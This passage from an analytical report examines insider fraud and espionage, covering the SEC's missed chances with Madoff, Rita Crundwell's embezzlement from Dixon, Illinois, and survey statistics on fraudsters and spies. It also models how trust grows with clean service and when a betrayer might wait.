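The SEC rejected Markopolos's second submission after one day, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General. In the two examinations that followed, staff gave too much weight to the theory that Madoff was front-running. The Washington team chose that theory because it specialised in front-running, although the hedge fund manager had not explicitly mentioned it. Front-running requires real trades, so staff who looked for it were assuming that Madoff's trades existed. The team decided that the NASD's data would take too long to review. Managers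 then moved the team to a project on mutual funds, and the team never returned to Madoff.

The SEC's New York office waited months for an examiner who understood options. Madoff then told the team that he had stopped using them, and the team dropped the subject. But experts for the SEC's Office of Inspector General later found that his own trade confirmations for Fairfield showed option trades in 2005. He also told the examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, and then "closer to 15". When they wanted to visit the feeder funds, their supervisor said no, apparently in part because he feared that the funds would withdraw their money and somebody would sue.

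The New York team did send one useful request, to Barclays Bank, which Madoff had said cleared trades for his brokers in London. Barclays replied in May 2005 that his firm had recently opened an account but had made no recent transactions in it. Barclays also mentioned a relationship with a British affiliate, which the SEC never contacted. The examiners closed the case without understanding how Madoff made his money, and their supervisor later said that "we never found [out] why he was making those returns."

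The enforcement investigation came closest to exposing him. Its staff had little experience of share or options trading. Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff* reports that one branch chief took an "instant dislike" to Markopolos and would not pick up the thick file he offered. Lamore suspected he was after a reward, and Markopolos had asked about one, but his motive had no bearing on the number of options in Chicago. The investigators took no further steps after the NASD told them that Madoff had no options positions on a date they had asked about.

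Madoff testified for several hours in May 2006 and had to give the number of his DTC account. The Independent reports that his answers were evasive and contradictory. According to The Royal Gazette, he later told Kotz's office that he had expected the SEC to call the DTC on Monday morning and thought "it was the end game, over". He was astonished when nobody called. The SEC made him register as an investment adviser that year, but the unit that examined advisers never visited him.

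The head of the SEC's examination office later said that her staff was small for the number of firms it oversaw and could not examine any of them comprehensively. That explanation is much less persuasive here than it would be for a fraud nobody had reported, because the SEC spent months questioning Madoff when requesting the DTC's records would have taken far less effort.

### How it ended

Madoff's scheme failed during the financial crisis of 2008, when clients asked to withdraw about $7 billion and he could not pay. On 10 December he told his sons that the investment business was a fraud. They informed the authorities, and the FBI arrested him the next day. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, and in June a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison.

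Madoff's fraud also reduced confidence in money managers among people who were not his victims. Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker, in *Trust Busting* (2018), used the locations of his victims to measure how exposed different parts of the United States were to the fraud. In the more exposed communities, people withdrew money from investment advisers in general and put more into banks. Advisers who also offered services involving more personal contact, such as financial planning, lost less. Their clients may have had good reason to trust an adviser they knew well, but personal contact is no substitute for an independent custodian, and many of Madoff's clients had known him personally too.

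## Rita Crundwell: one official in control of a town's accounts

Rita Crundwell, the comptroller of Dixon, Illinois, ran the city's finances and stole $53,740,394 between December 1990 and April 2012 from a city of fewer than 16,000 people. Unlike Madoff's clients, who never saw an independent record of their shares, the city was sent monthly bank statements that showed public funds paying for horses and jewellery. The bank addressed them to the city's own post office box, but Crundwell collected the mail.

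Crundwell admitted most of the details in the U.S. Attorney's Office *Plea Agreement* (2012). Prosecutors added more in the office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* (2013). The city also sued its auditors and its bank. Both settled before trial, so many of the claims against them remain allegations.

### From student job to sole control

Crundwell started work in Dixon's finance department in 1970, while still at high school. She learned quickly, and in 1983 she became both comptroller and treasurer. According to *Fraud in Dixon Illinois*, a university teaching case (Sawayda, 2015), people with questions were usually told to "ask Rita".

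The officials above Crundwell could not easily check what she told them. The mayor worked part time, and each council member oversaw an area such as streets or finance, often without training in it. According to NPR Illinois' *Big Theft, Little City* (2012), she received the city's income, moved it between accounts, paid the bills and picked up the mail. She also helped plan the budget and gave the auditors the documents that explained her payments.

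Her first known thefts came after 18 years at City Hall. Between 1988 and 1990 she took at least $25,000 from the account for Dixon's sister-city programme.

### How she moved the money

On 18 December 1990 Crundwell opened an account in the city's name at First Bank South, which later became part of Fifth Third Bank. She called it RSCDA, for "Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account". The city had no such fund, and only she could withdraw the money.

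Illinois passes a share of certain taxes to its cities, and Dixon's share arrived in an account at US Bank. Crundwell had money wired from there to other city accounts, including the Capital Development Fund. She then wrote cheques on that fund to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer and deposited them in the RSCDA account. Until that deposit, she had only moved money between genuine city accounts, which is a normal part of a comptroller's job.

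She justified the cheques with fake State of Illinois invoices, of which prosecutors counted 159. An auditor who saw one of these invoices could take "Treasurer" on the cheques to mean the state's treasurer, while the bank could take it to mean the city's.

On 8 September 2009, for example, Crundwell wrote cheques for $150,000 and $200,000 on two city accounts and paid both into the Capital Development Fund. Later that day she moved the $350,000 to the RSCDA account, using a false invoice for a sewer project to justify the transfer. She then paid $225,000 from RSCDA into her horse business's account. A week earlier she had written a cheque for that amount to buy a horse named Pizzazzy Lady, and it cleared the next day.

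### The shortfalls she explained

Crundwell stole about $181,000 in 1991 and $5.8 million in 2008, the year she took the most. In *Criminal Complaint* (2012), FBI agent Patrick Garry traced $30.2 million that went into the RSCDA account between July 2006 and March 2012, which is about $5.3 million a year and more than half of everything she stole. He found only six payments from the account, totaling $153,746, that were related to city business.

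The federal appeals court that upheld her sentence, in FindLaw's *United States of America v. Rita A. Crundwell* (2013), put the theft at an average of 28 per cent of the city's budget over the last six years, which implies a total budget of nearly $19 million a year. Morris Herald-News' *Dixon comptroller arrested in $30 million embezzlement scheme* (2012) put the budget at only $8 million to $9 million, which would mean she took about 60 per cent. The lower figure probably covers only the general fund, which pays for everyday services, so the court's percentage is safer to quote.

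The shortfall was too large to go unnoticed, so Crundwell told budget meetings that the economy was weak and that Illinois was late with its payments. Both explanations were believable, and the state was notorious for paying its cities late. The city cut its street department from nine people to six and resurfaced only 65 blocks in ten years. Police went without radio equipment, and the Daily Herald reported that some city employees had gone more than two years without a raise.

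The council could have checked the excuse about Illinois by asking the state what it had paid, or by reading the statements from US Bank. Garry learned from those statements that $2,783,912 in state tax money had arrived between September 2011 and February 2012. A council member with that figure would at least have known how much of the shortfall could be blamed on Illinois.

### What separate duties would have shown

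Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a finance office, one person might approve a payment, another make it, and a third compare the ledger with the bank's statement. Crundwell's theft depended on her holding several duties that Dixon could have given to other people.

| Duty | How Crundwell used it | What another person could have seen |
|---|---|---|
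| Opening accounts | Opened RSCDA alone | An account for a fund that did not exist |
| Signing cheques | Signed large cheques to "Treasurer" | Payments with no clear recipient |
| Confirming that work was done | Supplied false invoices | No sewer project |
| Collecting the mail | Hid the RSCDA statements | Public money spent on horses |
| Reporting the city's income | Blamed Illinois for the shortfalls | State payments that had already arrived |

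Handling the mail was probably the easiest of these duties to reassign. Even someone who knew no accounting could have opened the RSCDA statements and asked what the account was for.

According to the city's lawsuit, quoted in Hancox (2013), *Incredibly, Auditors Miss a $53 Million Fraud in Dixon, Illinois*, Dixon did divide the work of paying ordinary bills. A department head or commissioner approved each invoice, and someone filled in a requisition. The city's accounting firm, Clifton Gunderson, then entered the bill in the ledger and printed a cheque. A machine added three signatures, so they did not show that three people had read the cheque. The lawsuit alleged that Crundwell bypassed this process by typing and signing the cheques for her false invoices herself. The division of work therefore gave no protection, because she could pay without it.

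Separating duties costs money and requires more people than a small office may have. Christopher Marquet, a security consultant, told NPR Illinois that small businesses and charities often rely on a single bookkeeper for this reason. Separation can still fail if two people steal together, or if the second person trusts the first too much to check. The second risk was serious in Crundwell's office, where people settled their doubts by asking her.

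### A horse breeder's wealth

Crundwell earned $80,000 a year but owned about 400 horses, several homes and a $2.1 million motor home. People in Dixon knew she bred champions, and some assumed the horses had made her rich, while others thought she had inherited money. Mayor Jim Burke told CPA Practice Advisor (2013) that she spoke of selling horses for $400,000 or more. Such prices were possible, since one of her horses later sold at auction for $775,000.

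But hundreds of horses are expensive to keep. Between September 2011 and March 2012, Crundwell spent about $450,000 of the city's money on her horse farms, including more than $200,000 on feed, insurance and vets. A local reporter told NPR Illinois that anyone in the horse world would have known that champions do not necessarily make their owner rich. Her neighbours could see that her horses won trophies, but not how much they cost to keep. Like Ames's story about his wife's family, the explanation for her wealth rested on a real fact, but few people could estimate how much money was involved.

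Burke later said that her wealth had made him suspicious, but that Clifton Gunderson rebuffed him when he raised it. In 2011 a city commissioner was still praising her, saying "she looks after every tax dollar as if it were her own."

### Auditors who relied on the person they audited

An audit is supposed to give a city an outside opinion on its accounts. Clifton Gunderson had audited Dixon since 1988, according to the Star Tribune, but it also did the city's monthly bookkeeping and some of its payroll. It was therefore checking accounts it had helped prepare. The firm also prepared Crundwell's personal tax returns, and she had played on its softball team in the 1980s.

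The auditors' main evidence for the false payments was the invoices Crundwell gave them. The city's lawsuit alleged that these invoices lacked the Illinois Department of Transportation's logo, gave no contact number and misspelled "Section" as "Secton". One was dated 31 November. The lawsuit also alleged that the auditors never inspected any of the supposed projects, asked the city engineer about them or checked the council's minutes for its approval. Devon Bruce, the city's lawyer, said in a speech reported in 1440 WROK's *Who's to blame for allowing the city of Dixon to be fleeced* that a two-minute call to the state about any one invoice would have been enough.

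Auditors have a partial defence, because they check only a sample of payments and professional standards do not expect them to be experts in forged documents. Suppose Dixon paid 2,000 invoices a year, 18 of them false (roughly the rate the city alleged for the last decade), and the auditors picked 25 at random. They would have about a one-in-five chance of picking a false invoice in any one year, but about a nine-in-ten chance over ten years. Crundwell had also made the invoices specifically to show to auditors, so some auditors probably saw them. The appeals court thought the spot checks required by auditing standards should have exposed her long before 2012.

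According to court filings described by Shaw Local (2013), the auditors at Clifton even knew about the RSCDA account and confirmed that it held $142,000. Confirming a balance is a form of independent verification, but it only shows how much money is in an account on one day. In September 2011 alone, $785,000 went into RSCDA and about $627,000 came out. An auditor needed to see those payments, or to ask the council whether it knew about the account.

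Clifton gave up the audit in 2005, when new rules stopped firms from auditing clients for whom they did certain other work. Samuel Card, an accountant from a nearby town, took over. The city alleged that Clifton kept doing the audit and that Card merely signed it. Clifton said it had only compiled basic financial information for him. According to a notice reproduced by Edgar County Watchdogs, regulators later fined Clifton $40,000 over its audits from 2002 to 2005, in which it had failed to design procedures that would have detected significant fraud.

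### The bank and the settlements

The city's lawyers alleged in Power Rogers' *New evidence leads to new allegations in the Dixon Illinois banking malpractice* (2013) that First Bank South let Crundwell open the account without a valid council resolution. They also argued that the bank's own statements and cancelled cheques showed more than $40 million moving into the account from the Capital Development Fund. A former branch manager said the cheques should have named the City of Dixon, not just "Treasurer".

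According to CPA Practice Advisor, Fifth Third replied that the city had been negligent and that the secret account was not listed as a city account. The city clearly had been careless, but the bank's claim about the account is hard to accept, because Garry found that the bank's records named the City of Dixon as the primary account holder.

In September 2013 the defendants agreed to pay Dixon $40 million. CliftonLarsonAllen, Clifton Gunderson's successor after a merger, was to pay $35.15 million, Fifth Third $3.85 million and Card's firm $1 million, according to The Bond Buyer's *Illinois City Settles Lawsuit Over Thieving Ex-Comptroller*. The bank did not admit liability. Accounting Today's *CliftonLarsonAllen to Pay $35M to Settle City Lawsuit* reports that the mayor expected the settlement and the sale of Crundwell's property to bring in at least $50 million, before expenses of about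 $10 million. By then, residents had gone without some services for two decades.

### How a colleague found the account

Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave in 2011, on top of her four weeks of paid holiday. In October the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, was covering for Crundwell. Crundwell usually told Swanson which account statements to request from the bank, Fifth Third, but this time Swanson was in a hurry and asked for all the city's statements.

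One of the statements was for an account called RSCDA, which Swanson had never heard of. It listed 84 cheques and 40 other withdrawals in September, and none seemed to be for city business. Swanson took it to Burke, who did not recognise the account either and called the FBI. Agents asked him to keep quiet while they investigated. Crundwell kept her access during the investigation, as Ames and Montes had during theirs, and went on stealing until agents arrested her on 17 April 2012.

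She first told investigators that she had begun in 1999 or 2000 and taken about $10 million. She admitted the earlier date and the larger sum only when they showed her the evidence. In February 2013 a judge sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison. She was released early, in August 2021.

### Compulsory leave and job rotation

Compulsory leave is meant to produce this kind of discovery. An employer requires everyone who controls money to stay away long enough for somebody else to do their work. This can expose a fraud that needs regular attention, such as Crundwell's, which required her to keep the RSCDA statements from her colleagues every month.

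Yet she had often been away at horse shows before, and nobody had caught her. Some fraud surveys treat refusing to take leave as a warning sign, but Crundwell took far more than her allowance. Her earlier absences were safe because she controlled what other people saw while she was gone. A relative or a colleague collected the mail and put hers aside, and Swanson asked the bank only for the accounts Crundwell had named. Leave is therefore a much better check if the stand-in gets complete records directly from the bank and the absent employee has no say in what they see. The stand-in also has to recognise a problem and report it. Swanson might have noticed nothing if the payments had gone to a company with a plausible name, such as "Dixon Sewer Services".

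Job rotation moves people to new posts permanently, so a successor has to understand any odd account. A temporary stand-in can leave it for the usual person to explain when she returns. To rotate the job regularly, Dixon would have had to train a second person to run its finances. That is expensive for a small city, but it would have made Dixon less dependent on Crundwell.

Replacing a reviewer helps little if the new one relies on the same evidence. Shaw Local names different Clifton partners in charge of the Dixon account before 2005 and after 2008, and Card began signing the audits between those years. The theft continued throughout.

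Both checks are also weaker against spies. Crundwell's fraud left a trail in the city's accounts, but someone filling in for Montes would have found only a good Cuba analyst's work. Ames and Hanssen changed jobs repeatedly, and some of their moves gave them access to new secrets they could sell.

After the arrest, Dixon hired a new finance director, who divided the work so that nobody, including her, could complete a whole financial process alone. The city's mail now goes straight to City Hall.

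## How typical these cases are

Crundwell stole $53.7 million over more than two decades, but the typical workplace fraud is far smaller and ends much sooner. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey of investigators by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, reports a median loss of $104,000 and a median duration of 12 months. Ames, Hanssen and Montes were also unusual, since most known American spies lasted less than five years. Larger samples of fraud and espionage help show which features of the five cases are common and which made them famous. But these samples include only people who were eventually identified, so they are less informative than their size suggests.

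Between July and September 2025, ACFE asked certified fraud examiners around the world to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. It counted only frauds against the organisation the perpetrator worked for, so Madoff, whose victims were his clients, would probably not qualify. Asking for only the largest case also makes fraud look more expensive than it is, because many examiners had investigated several. About three in ten respondents had investigated more than 20 frauds in the previous two years.

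The way Crundwell was caught was more typical than her theft. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as any other method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Dixon's weak controls were also typical. Examiners named a lack of controls as the main cause of a third of the frauds, and only 8 per cent of the victim organisations with fewer than 100 employees rotated jobs or made people take holidays.

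### Length of service

In ACFE's survey, people who had worked somewhere longer committed costlier frauds:

| Length of service | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 10% | $50,000 | $10,000 to $240,000 |
| 1–5 years | 45% | $100,000 | $20,000 to $494,000 |
| 6–10 years | 23% | $138,000 | $30,000 to $984,000 |
| Over 10 years | 21% | $200,000 | $32,000 to $1.1 million |

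The median loss was four times as high for frauds by employees with more than ten years' service as for those by first-year employees, but losses in the two groups overlap a good deal. A quarter of the frauds by the longer-serving group cost $32,000 or less, while a quarter of those by first-year employees cost at least $240,000.

At the same time, 55 per cent of the cases involved someone with five years' service or less. ACFE did not count honest employees, so nobody can tell from its figures whether newer employees are more likely to commit fraud. Imagine an industry with 10,000 workers and 100 frauds a year, 55 of them by people with up to five years' service, as in ACFE's data. If 7,000 of the workers are that new, about 0.8 per cent of them commit fraud each year, compared with 1.5 per cent of their longer-serving colleagues. If only 4,000 are that new, the rates are about 1.4 per cent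 and 0.75 per cent, and the newer workers are nearly twice as likely to commit fraud.

Each examiner reports their largest case, which distorts the shares further. If long-serving fraudsters steal more, their cases are more likely to be an examiner's largest, and so will be overrepresented in the survey.

Rank may explain much of the difference in losses. The median fraud cost $50,000 when the culprit was an ordinary employee, $125,000 for a manager and $475,000 for an owner or executive. People who stay longer tend to rise higher, and a finance director who turns dishonest after two years can probably steal more than a warehouse worker who has been there for twenty. To isolate the effect of length of service, a researcher would have to compare people of equal rank who had served for different periods. Even that comparison would miss part of the effect of earned trust, because promotion is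 one of the main ways an organisation rewards a good record with wider access.

It is also unclear how examiners measured service, because ACFE asked how long the person had worked for the employer at the time of the fraud, and a fraud can last for years. If a bookkeeper began stealing in her fourth year and was caught in her twelfth, an examiner could reasonably have put her in either of two groups. If examiners mostly counted up to the discovery, long frauds would have ended up in the long-service groups, and longer frauds have had more time to grow.

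### Clean records and warning signs

Most of the fraudsters in the survey had nothing in their past that vetting could have found. ACFE reports that 88 per cent had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, as far as the examiners knew, and 4 per cent had a previous conviction. Employers had run background checks on 64 per cent of the fraudsters before hiring them, and 88 per cent of those checks found nothing of concern. The other 12 per cent found at least one problem, and the employer still hired the person.

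A clean background check is therefore weak reassurance, but checks may still be useful. The survey leaves out any frauds that firms prevented by turning away applicants with fraud convictions. A record might also help employers assess the people they do hire. About 10 per cent of the fraudsters had previously been charged with fraud. If only 1 per cent of honest employees have been, a previous charge is a good reason for caution, even though looking for one would miss most fraudsters.

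ACFE also asked the examiners which of 20 kinds of behaviour the fraudster had shown. They reported at least one in 84 per cent of cases. The most common was living beyond one's means (39 per cent), as Ames and Crundwell did, followed by financial difficulties (29 per cent). Only 12 per cent of fraudsters were unwilling to share their duties. Even fewer refused to take holidays, although the median loss in those cases was $250,000.

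The examiners answered after they knew who was guilty, so an employer who watched for these signs might not catch most fraudsters. People may not notice a colleague's new car until he turns out to be a thief, and then see it as evidence that he was living beyond his means.

The more serious problem is that ACFE did not ask how many honest employees behave in the same ways. If each of the 20 signs applied to only 5 per cent of honest employees, independently of the others, about 64 per cent would show at least one. The table shows what this would mean for an organisation with 10,000 employees, where 100 are fraudsters and 84 of the fraudsters show at least one sign.

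| Honest employees who show a sign | Honest people under suspicion | Fraudsters under suspicion | Chance that a suspect is a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 84 | 14.5% |
| 64% | 6,336 | 84 | 1.3% |
| 84% | 8,316 | 84 | 1% |

In the last row, the signs don't help identify fraudsters, because an employee who shows them is no more likely to be a fraudster than anyone else on the payroll. ACFE's figure of 84 per cent is compatible with all three rows.

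Research on spies has the same gap. Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, studied 150 cases for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security. They found that 80 per cent of the spies had at least one issue that counts against people under federal security clearance rules, such as debt, heavy drinking or foreign ties. But they could not tell how much this differed from the rate among people with clearances who never spied, and they concluded that such signs alone cannot predict espionage. They also relied on public sources, which give far more personal detail about serious cases than obscure ones.

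For one sign, having foreign relatives, there is at least a rough comparison with cleared staff in general. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, an older analysis of 148 cases for the Defense Security Service, reported that 39 per cent of American spies had foreign relatives. It described this as substantially higher than among cleared staff but gave no figure for them. In most cases the relative had nothing to do with the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. Foreign relatives may therefore be more common among spies without being the reason they spied.

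### How long spies last

PERSEREC later extended its database. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, grouped by when they began:

| How long they spied | Began 1947–79 | Began 1980–89 | Began 1990–2015 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before passing anything | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
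| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |

Ames, Hanssen and Montes each spied for more than five years, which only about a quarter of known spies did. Ames was also exceptionally well paid. Herbig and Wiskoff thought at most four of the 150 spies they studied had received $1 million or more, and 67 had apparently received nothing. Ames and Hanssen were more typical in volunteering. Of the 207 people whose route into spying is known, 120 (58 per cent) volunteered, and foreign intelligence services, friends or relatives recruited the others.

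Not everyone in the database was a trusted insider. Sixty-two of the 209 had no security clearance when they began, and about a third of those relied on an accomplice who had access to secrets. Herbig also included people who leaked secrets to the press or broke export laws. One of them, Marc Knapp, was an unemployed collector of military hardware who offered a fighter jet to an undercover agent he believed was buying for Iran.

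Herbig's tables on background and employment give these people's ages when they began spying, but not how long they had served. Seventy-eight began before they were 30, 63 in their thirties and 68 at 40 or older. Age is a poor substitute for length of service because, although a 22-year-old cannot have served for long, a 45-year-old might have joined the previous month. Montes sought access to secrets with the intention of spying, but Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people do. At least six people in the 2002 sample had passed a security screening while they were already spying.

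The share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 per cent of those who began before 1980 to 18 per cent of those who began after 1989. Herbig calls this heartening, and better counterintelligence may be part of the reason. But the figures could not include someone who started in 2008 and was still undiscovered in 2015, and the longest careers often take the longest to discover. They also leave out the diplomat Victor Manuel Rocha, whose work for Cuba stayed hidden for about 50 years.

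The two editions of the database show this delay. In 2002 Herbig and Wiskoff knew of 64 people who had begun spying in the 1980s, and the authorities had stopped 29 of them before they passed any information. By 2017 the total for that decade had risen to 74, but the number stopped before passing anything was still 29. Unless Herbig reclassified some older cases, all ten additional spies had passed information.

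### Who is missing from the samples

Ames, Hanssen, Montes, Madoff and Crundwell became famous largely because they went undetected for so long and did so much damage. Their cases are therefore no guide to how long betrayal usually lasts. A firm that catches a thief in her second month does not get an official inquiry, so someone who read only those inquiries would think checks nearly always fail. Few people remember Michael Tobias, a young American sailor who stole cryptographic cards in the 1980s and telephoned the US Secret Service to try to sell them back.

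People who fail early also differ from those who last. In Herbig and Wiskoff's sample, the median age at the start was 24 for those stopped at the first attempt and 34 for those who passed information. Volunteers made up 92 per cent of the first group and 53 per cent of the second. Only three of the 54 recruits failed at the first attempt, perhaps because recruiters choose people with good access and take time to assess them. If early failures differ this much from spies caught later, spies who were never caught may differ from both.

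Warning signs may be less common among betrayers who are never caught. Fischer found that spies who were stopped before they passed any secrets were more likely to have abused alcohol or drugs than those who succeeded. If visible problems make betrayers easier to catch, those problems will be more common among known betrayers than among betrayers as a whole.

Institutions also keep some cases quiet. Under a secret 1954 agreement, the CIA could decide whether to refer an employee suspected of a crime to the Justice Department. Few cases of spying by intelligence officers became public until President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. The government then began to prosecute spies more readily, and Congress passed laws that made it easier to protect secrets in court. Authorities arrested 62 Americans for espionage-related crimes in the 1980s. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute this apparent wave of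 spying mainly to the change in prosecution policy.

Employers can be just as secretive. In ACFE's survey, 46 per cent of cases were never reported to the police, and 35 per cent of the employers who kept quiet did so partly because they feared bad publicity. The survey includes cases that court records miss, because examiners could describe a case without naming the culprit or the victim. It still leaves out every fraud that nobody investigated. The examiners estimated that organisations lose 5 per cent of revenue to fraud, but this is an opinion, and ACFE accepts that the true extent may never be fully measurable.

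An employer could get a more accurate picture of fraud by choosing staff at random and auditing them as thoroughly as it would audit suspects. The audits might uncover frauds that nobody had reported, and would show how many honest people also live beyond their means. This would be much harder with espionage because spies are so rare. If one cleared employee in 10,000 were a spy, an agency would need to investigate about 10,000 people in depth to have a reasonable chance of including one, and a spy as careful as Montes might still pass.

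## How trust grew and why betrayal went unnoticed: the cases compared

Some of the five betrayers worked honestly for two decades before they turned, while Montes was disloyal before her agency hired her. All five then continued for nearly nine years or longer. In the table, exposure means arrest, and Montes's first betrayal is her agreement to help Cuba.

| Insider | Entry to first betrayal | First betrayal to exposure | What trust rested on | Missing check | What exposed the insider |
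|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 23 years | Almost 9 years | Membership of a screened service, and good results in New York | Comparing his bank deposits with his Soviet meetings | That comparison, made in 1992 |
| Hanssen | Almost 4 years | 21 years, with long breaks | Vetting, length of service and a respectable private life | Reading the computer log, and asking about his finances | A file from a Russian source |
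| Montes | None at the DIA (5 years after she joined the government) | Almost 17 years | Excellent analysis and colleagues' praise | Sharing the FBI's clues with the DIA | Those clues, once the DIA saw them |
| Madoff | Disputed: 10 to 30 years after he founded his firm | 16 to more than 30 years | Steady returns, prompt payment and other investors' word | An independent record of his shares | Withdrawals he could not pay, then his confession |
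| Crundwell | 18 years | 24 years | Length of service and skill with the accounts | A second person opening the bank statements | A colleague who asked the bank for every statement |

Ames and Crundwell gained their access honestly and misused it later. Hanssen and Montes gained much of theirs after they began spying, so their managers were rewarding people who had already spied for years. Madoff's clients similarly rewarded his fraud when they sent him more money because of profits he had invented.

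### Whether routine monitoring caught anyone

Routine monitoring caught none of the five, if that means scheduled checks on everyone in a post, suspected or not. Ames and Montes passed polygraph tests, Hanssen and Montes kept their access after reinvestigations, and Dixon's auditors missed Crundwell's thefts year after year. Crundwell's case comes closest to an exception. The city clerk found her secret account during an ordinary monthly task, but only because the clerk happened to do it differently that day.

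This is a poor argument against routine monitoring, though, because much of that monitoring never took place. The FBI logged Hanssen's searches but did not read the log. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General described the bureau's security programme before his arrest as based on trust, with managers assuming that employees would stay loyal throughout their careers. The SEC examined Madoff's investment business only after specific doubts arose about him or an associate, so the business faced hardly any routine checks.

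Routine records also helped expose people whom routine checks had missed. The FBI's ordinary surveillance of Soviet officials supplied the dates of Ames's lunches, and old travel vouchers confirmed one of Montes's trips. Famous, long-lasting cases also leave out everyone whom a routine check caught in the first year.

### What a clean record proves

Imagine 10,000 insiders, of whom 100 (1 per cent) are disloyal from the start. Each year, every disloyal insider has a 10 per cent chance of making a visible slip and losing the job, while loyal insiders never slip. After 20 years about 12 of the 100 are still in place, because 0.9 to the 20th power is about 0.12. With 9,900 loyal colleagues also still there, the chance that any remaining insider is disloyal has fallen from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If disloyal insiders never slip visibly, all 100 remain and the chance is still 1 per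 cent.

Meanwhile, access has probably grown. A clerk who could have exposed one secret source on her first day might now be able to expose fifty. If the harm she could do is proportional to her access, the expected harm is proportional to her access multiplied by the chance that she is disloyal.

| Yearly chance of a visible slip | Chance of disloyalty after 20 clean years | Expected harm with 50 times the access, compared with the first day |
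|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50 times |
| 5% | 0.36% | 18 times |
| 10% | 0.12% | 6 times |
| 25% | 0.003% | About one-sixth |

If a disloyal employee has a 10 per cent chance of slipping each year, 20 clean years are good evidence of loyalty, but the expected harm still rises about sixfold. To keep the expected harm level, the employer would have to limit the growth in access to about eightfold over the 20 years, or 11 per cent a year.

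This calculation makes the institution look safer than it is, because it leaves out insiders who turn after joining, as Ames, Hanssen and Crundwell did. If one loyal insider in a thousand also turned each year, the chance that an insider with 20 clean years was disloyal would be about 0.9 per cent, hardly lower than on the first day. Newly disloyal insiders would keep replacing those who slipped up and left.

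A slip also helps expose a betrayal only if somebody acts on it. Ames and Hanssen slipped repeatedly in front of colleagues and supervisors and kept their jobs, so their agencies were much closer to the top row of the table than a list of their lapses would suggest.

### When it pays to wait

A calculating insider might behave perfectly until his access was worth using, rather than slip at a steady rate. In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the economist Joel Sobel modelled a person deciding whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy and can show reliability only through actions. A friend and an enemy therefore both have a reason to give accurate information or do useful work. An enemy may tell the truth while little is at stake, then deceive when the gain is large enough to justify losing all credibility.

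Suppose a financial adviser secretly wants his client to lose money. He will give her four tips. Each of the first three can gain or lose her £1,000, and the last can gain or lose her £20,000. She will stop listening after one bad tip, so if he lies at once, she loses only £1,000. If he gives three good tips first, she gains £3,000 and then loses £20,000, a net loss of £17,000. It is still reasonable for her to listen, since he might well be on her side and the early tips are valuable either way. Sobel also used the theory to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. Someone who expects to gain from future dealings has a selfish reason to stay honest, but that reason disappears when a single betrayal becomes worth more than those dealings.

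A simpler rule, which is not Sobel's, applies to an insider who plans one final betrayal. Let *d* be the discount factor, meaning how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Let *q* be the yearly risk of exposure and *g* the yearly growth of access. Waiting another year pays if

*d*(1 − *q*)(1 + *g*) > 1.

Suppose betraying now is worth 1 to an insider and betraying next year will be worth 1 + *g*, where *g* is the growth in his access. He has a 1 − *q* chance of still being in place next year, and he values a gain then at *d* times the same gain now. If *d* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.05, he should wait only if his access will grow by more than 10.8 per cent. Fiftyfold growth over 20 years is about 21.6 per cent a year, so he would keep waiting until the growth slowed, perhaps after his last promotion or just before he retired. This calculation covers only one year ahead,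 so it can be wrong if he expects three years without any new access and then a very large promotion.

Closer checks raise *q* and slower promotion lowers *g*. Under this rule, both encourage a determined betrayer to act sooner, though he will have less access when he does.

Patient betrayals like this have happened. In the early 1920s the Cheka, the Soviet secret police, either created or took over an opposition group known as the Trust. Most anti-Soviet Russians rallied to it, and several Western intelligence services secretly supported it. After several years the Cheka arrested the group's leaders and destroyed it.

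Most of the five betrayers did nothing like this. Montes passed secrets to Cuba throughout her years at the DIA, Crundwell stole year after year, and Madoff kept sending out false statements. Ames planned a single sale but went back to the KGB within a month of his first payment. Hanssen's second period of spying is a little closer to this pattern. He had spent four years at headquarters learning secrets, and he sold some of the most damaging within two months of approaching the KGB. But he had stopped spying in 1981 because his wife found out, which doesn't fit well with a plan to save up secrets.

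The waiting rule assumes that a betrayal ends the insider's career. These insiders kept their jobs because nobody noticed, and a thief who can steal every month without losing her job has no reason to wait for one large theft. Some of them also wanted money right away, since Ames had debts and Crundwell had horses to feed. Stopping would not have made them safe either, because evidence of their past crimes would have remained, and Madoff could not stop without repaying money he did not have.

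Five cases cannot show that insiders who wait for the right moment to betray their institutions are rare. Those who are still waiting, or who retire before the moment comes, have given investigators nothing to find, so they are missing from the sample.

### Half-true excuses and scattered reports

Many of the excuses that protected these people were partly true. Illinois did pay its cities late, and Crundwell's horses did win prizes. Hanssen claimed his family was wealthy, and his mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s. The CIA had an explanation for Ames's money on file before the KGB paid him anything. When the agency vetted his future wife in 1984, it interviewed five of her friends and associates, and some said she came from a prominent, wealthy family. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, nobody checked her finances in Colombia to confirm this. Managers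 who ask only whether an explanation is plausible will accept one like this, so they also need to ask how much of the money it accounts for.

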